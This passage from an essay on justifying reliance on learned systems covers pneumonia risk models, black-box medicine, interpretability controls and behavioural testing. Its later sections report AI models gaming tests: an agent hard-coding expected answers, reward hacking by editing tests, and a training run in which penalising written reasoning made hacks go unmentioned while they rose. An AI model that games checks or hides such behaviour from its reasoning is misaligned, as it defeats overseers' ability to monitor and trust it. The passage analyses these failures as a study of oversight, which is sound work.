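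The models could therefore recognise the problem, but they rarely mentioned it unless asked. The study attributes this to training that rewards helpfulness, which is plausible, but it did not compare models with different training. Besides changing the setting, the academic prompt told the models to think about causes, an instruction that a fairer comparison would have left out. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models tested, also graded the answers, including its own. The researcher checked only 50 of its grades and agreed with 90% of them.

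A model's exam results are therefore a poor guide to the advice it gives at work. A manager who wants to know whether AI caused the lower labour costs should ask that directly. These findings don't show that models are less cautious than human consultants, since no consultants took part.

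## What evidence justifies relying on a learned system?

A system can predict accurately and still be dangerous to act on. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). On one set of records, neural networks did best by a wide margin, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. AUC is the chance that a program gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

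The reason came from a less accurate program that produced rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other patients. The team asked doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Because doctors consider asthma a serious risk, they usually sent these patients straight to hospital, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

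### Why the asthma rule was true and dangerous

Some invented figures show the problem. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and the records of 1,000 patients with asthma look like this:

| Care | Patients with asthma | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Ordinary | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |

A program that predicts a 6.5% risk for patients with asthma is right, and it will be right about next year's patients as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. Testing it on records kept out of the training data would not expose a problem, because those patients received the same care.

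Suppose the hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. The patients with asthma lose the treatment that kept their risk low. If they die at the same rate at home as in ordinary care, 200 of the next 1,000 will die instead of 65. The number could be higher, since doctors probably gave ordinary care to the mildest cases. In Pearl's notation, the program estimated P(death | asthma), but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)).

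The team knew several ways to remove the asthma rule from a neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but stored it as a single number that anyone could find and change.

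### Must doctors understand a system that works?

The philosopher Alex London thinks people who insist on explanations hold AI to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without being sure how it works. Explanations can also mislead, as they did when doctors gave heart patients drugs to suppress extra beats. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because people can explain it, some patients may die as a result. London therefore wants validated accuracy to count for more, and regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks it has been tested on.

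Researchers learned that lithium works by comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. The program's AUC of 0.86 on old records is a different kind of evidence, because nobody acted on its predictions. An equivalent trial would have some hospitals follow the program's advice and others not, and then compare their death rates.

Researchers have run trials like this for other systems. In 2025 Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported on 105,934 Swedish women whose breast scans were randomly assigned to standard reading, usually by two radiologists, or to reading with help from AI. With AI, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% fewer scans to read. These results are evidence about what happens when doctors use the system, and people can accept that evidence without knowing how the network recognises a tumour. However,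 finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer women will die.

London's argument therefore supports using a system after a good trial, even if no one can explain it, but not using the pneumonia networks just because they were accurate. A trial of those networks could have exposed the asthma rule, but only after patients had gone home and died. Someone who had read the rule could see the danger before the trial began.

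### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán gives a more general defence of systems that nobody fully understands. It builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. I can know by looking that there is a tree outside without knowing how my eyes work. In 2018 Durán and Nico Formanek extended reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result *computational reliabilism*. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

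We can't see directly that a program is reliable, so Durán lists four indicators:

- People have verified that the program carries out its calculations correctly, and validated its results against known cases.
- The results hold up when someone varies the assumptions.
- Similar methods have a good history.
- Experts in the subject judge the program and its results to be sound.

The pneumonia networks would have done well on validation. An expert would have rejected them only if the expert had known about the asthma rule, and the doctors learned of that rule from a different program.

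The networks also illustrate an old objection to reliabilism called the generality problem. Any belief comes from a process that we can describe in many ways, and how reliable the process is depends on the description. The networks were reliable as a way of predicting deaths among patients who receive the usual care, but not as a way of predicting deaths among patients sent home. Computational reliabilism therefore helps only once someone has specified what the system will be used for. Durán and Jongsma accept part of this, since they hold that a trustworthy result is not enough to justify a doctor in acting on it.

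### Models that people can read

Caruana and colleagues wanted to avoid having to choose between accuracy and understanding. They returned to the pneumonia problem with a model that adds up separate contributions:

log odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *f*(age, cancer) + …

A doctor can look at each *f* as a curve, or as a coloured grid for a pair of features. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, enough to raise a patient's risk from 10% to about 23%.

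On records of 14,199 patients, this model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). It had learned the asthma rule, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death, two patterns the earlier team had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Anyone who agrees can delete or redraw the curves for these two factors.

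It is less clear what to draw instead. Deleting the asthma curve treats asthma patients as having average risk, although the doctors thought their risk without hospital care was much higher. The right value can't be estimated from the records if hardly any of these patients went home. Caruana and colleagues also say that their models are not causal, and leave it to experts to work out why a pattern exists. Experts are likely to notice a pattern that contradicts what they know, but they may accept a confounded pattern that fits their expectations, as many doctors did when women who took hormones had less heart disease.

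The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions if a readable model is available. She objects to the common practice of keeping the black box and adding a second program to explain it. If the explanation matches the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. She also thinks the black box is often no more accurate than a readable model. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used, predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In data from Florida, three simple rules were about as accurate. They predicted a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

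Rudin's advice is good for records with a few dozen well-defined entries, but it gets harder to follow as systems grow. Caruana and colleagues' model for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had over 4,000 terms. They examined its predictions for three patients instead of reading the whole model. Nobody has built a readable model that answers questions as well as a language model, so people who want to use language models have to rely on other evidence.

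### What each kind of evidence supports

People can have four kinds of evidence about a learned system, and the pneumonia network shows what each is good for.

| Evidence | What it justifies | The pneumonia network |
|---|---|---|
| A track record | Relying on predictions while conditions stay the same | It predicted deaths well under the usual care |
| Success across varied conditions | Relying on it within the range of conditions tested | Nobody had tested it where asthma patients received ordinary care |
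| Experiments on its inputs or internal parts | Predicting how its output will change | Changing "asthma" from no to yes could have revealed the rule |
| A known mechanism | Predicting what happens in new conditions, if the mechanism still operates there | Doctors knew that treatment was keeping asthma patients alive |

A track record is easy to collect, but it provides little evidence about rare disasters. If a system makes no serious mistakes in 300 cases, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, someone would need about 30,000 cases without a serious mistake. Even then, the result holds only for cases of the same kind.

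Testing a system under new conditions can reveal failures that more testing under the same conditions would miss. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.82 on X-rays from a third. The network could identify which system an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Because the pneumonia rates differed so much, a program that used only this information would have scored 0.86 on the first test.

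However, the test conditions have to vary in the respect that matters. Testing the pneumonia risk model in 50 more hospitals would not have helped if all 50 sent asthma patients to intensive care. Tests of causal reasoning have a similar weakness when thousands of questions can be answered with the same shortcut.

A known mechanism is the best guide to conditions that nobody has tested, which is why forecasters still trust physics-based models on record heat. But knowing how a learned system works is different from knowing how the thing it predicts works. Caruana and colleagues' curves show exactly how their model arrives at a low risk for asthma patients, but to understand why those patients survive, a reader has to know what happens in the hospital.

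### The case for testing behaviour

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as biologists and psychologists study animals and people, by changing their surroundings and recording what they do, because agents with the same score can differ in important ways. Suppose two agents are asked to fix a faulty program, and both pass every test. One found the underlying fault, and the other wrote in the right answers for the cases the tests covered. Their scores are the same, so a buyer can't use them to decide which agent to trust with the next program.

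More formally, they say a score fails to identify a property if two systems can have the same score but differ in that property. A behavioural test adds a measurement on which the systems would differ. For the two agents, that measurement could be the size and structure of their code changes.

In one example from robotics, researchers compared learned controllers for walking robots with a simple program that moved the legs rhythmically and ignored the sensors. The two did about equally well on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, but the simple program kept working. In another experiment, Cherep and colleagues changed prices, ratings and sales nudges one at a time on shopping websites while AI agents were using them. The agents responded to all of these changes much more strongly than human shoppers did.

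A big practical advantage of this approach is that it works on systems whose inner workings nobody can interpret. The 1990s team could have taken a patient's record, changed only the asthma entry, and seen whether the neural network's predicted risk went down. They could have repeated this for each of the 46 features, a manageable number of experiments.

However, a network's response to one feature can depend on the others. Forty-six features form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and a language model can receive far more varied input. The tester has to guess which changes matter and then judge whether the response is a mistake. In the asthma case, someone who saw the predicted risk fall would still have needed a doctor to explain why this was dangerous. A capable agent may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

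Cherep and colleagues accept that behavioural tests should complement benchmarks and studies of a network's internal workings. They are right that a benchmark score alone is not enough, and a test that varies one thing at a time is better evidence than another thousand ordinary cases. But such tests justify trusting a system only in the kinds of situation they cover.

### Finding explanations in random networks

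Looking inside a network seems more promising than testing it, because an explanation of how it works might apply to situations nobody has tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers find such explanations too easily. The title refers to a 2009 experiment that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

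The mistake was to test many spots without allowing for luck. If someone tests 10,000 spots and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 500 will pass even if none of them does anything. Statisticians can correct for this.

Neural networks have a version of the problem that is harder to correct. To find out what a network represents, researchers often train a *probe*, a simple program that reads some fact from the network's internal numbers. Liu and colleagues used a method of this kind to search for forces and ellipses inside a network that predicted orbits. A probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell whether a film review was favourable from the internal numbers of the language model BERT. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. But they did about as well on copies of BERT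 whose adjustable numbers were random.

A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with "wonderful" and which with "boring", even though the network itself has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every such result with results from random networks:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
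2. Replace the network's adjustable numbers with random ones and repeat the whole procedure, say 100 times.
3. Count how many random networks score at least as well as the trained one. Add 1 to this count and divide by 101.

If no random network does as well, the result is 1/101, or about 1%. This is the *p*-value, the standard measure of how easily chance could produce a score at least that good. The experiment on film reviews failed this test at every layer, and the one on identifying parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. A third experiment tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of this information was already in the numbers that represent each word, before the network did any further calculation. The later layers of the trained network added something, since by the end they clearly beat those of the random networks.

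Mai and colleagues used a similar control when they adjusted randomly chosen components of a model as well as the ones they suspected of causing an illusion.

Beating a random network is only a first step, because several incompatible explanations may still fit. For example, a tiny network might have two parts, A and B, that both copy the input, and answer "yes" if either part does. If a researcher switches off one part alone, the network's answers stay the same, so the other part seems to explain everything. To discover that both matter, the researcher has to force each part in turn to "yes" when the input is "no". Each time, the network answers "yes", which an explanation involving only the other part would not predict.

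Two experiments are enough to settle the matter here, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which experiments would be. Research on the insides of networks still has value, because researchers can alter any part of a network and run it again as often as they like, which no doctor can do with a patient. But researchers need controls to show that they have found a mechanism, just as doctors need them to show that they have found a cure.

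### When training breaks a useful correlation

Developers read the reasoning that language models write before answering to look for problems such as *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by editing the tests. This reasoning is useful as long as it usually contains some mention of hacking when a model hacks, even if it doesn't describe what the network calculates.

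Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how this correlation can fail. In a small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

- Terms related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning by the end of training.
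- Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent. If the 26% rise applies to hacks of every kind, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. The number of hacks visible in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to about 80.

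Whatever leads a model to hack usually also leads it to write about hacking, so the writing is a good sign of the hack, just as a low barometer reading is a good sign of a storm. Penalising the writing removes the sign but not the cause, so the model still hacks but no longer writes about it.

The evidence comes from one small run, and Google detected hacks by features of the solutions, which may also be an imperfect guide. But in a comparable Google run where the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the drop. In its October 2026 post on developing Gemini 4 Argon, Google cited the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

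Leaving a model's written reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, partly because they can do more reasoning without writing it down.

The same thing can happen to any measure that training rewards, including benchmark scores and the approval of human raters. A track record collected before the training is then weak evidence about the system afterwards. Google could see what had gone wrong because it could check the solutions as well as the reasoning. Anyone who uses a sign to monitor a system should keep that sign out of the training and occasionally check it against other evidence.

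### Results that anyone can check

For some results, the reliability of the system that produced them doesn't matter. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) describes an example. In November 2026 OpenAI used AI to settle how many steps it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. In the standard linear-circuit model, which allows only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, OpenAI proved that about *n*√(log *n*) steps are enough and that no method can use fewer. For a million measurements, log *n* is about 20 and √(log *n*) is about 4.5, but the formulas leave out constant factors that affect the actual speed.

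Maier reports that the result has a proof checked in Lean, a language in which a fairly small program can verify that every step follows from the ones before. The proof would be just as good if the AI had found it by luck, so nobody has to know how the AI found it, whether the AI usually gets such things right, or whether it understood what it was doing. The Greek Empiricists thought it mattered only whether a remedy worked, and here a computer can establish completely that the proof works.

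People still have to trust the checking program, which many others have used and examined. Someone also has to read the theorem, though not the proof, to make sure it is the intended one, because the program would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement too.

Software tests offer a weaker version of the same protection, because a program that passes its tests may fail on other input, and a model may have found a way to pass them without solving the problem. Most of what people want from language models cannot be checked this way. Nobody can prove, for example, that a patient will survive at home or that a subsidy will reduce erosion.

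A proof can still help with part of such a question. Someone could write a machine-checked proof of the adjustment formula used for the barometer and the kidney stones, but it would rest on the assumption that the analyst had adjusted for the right variables.
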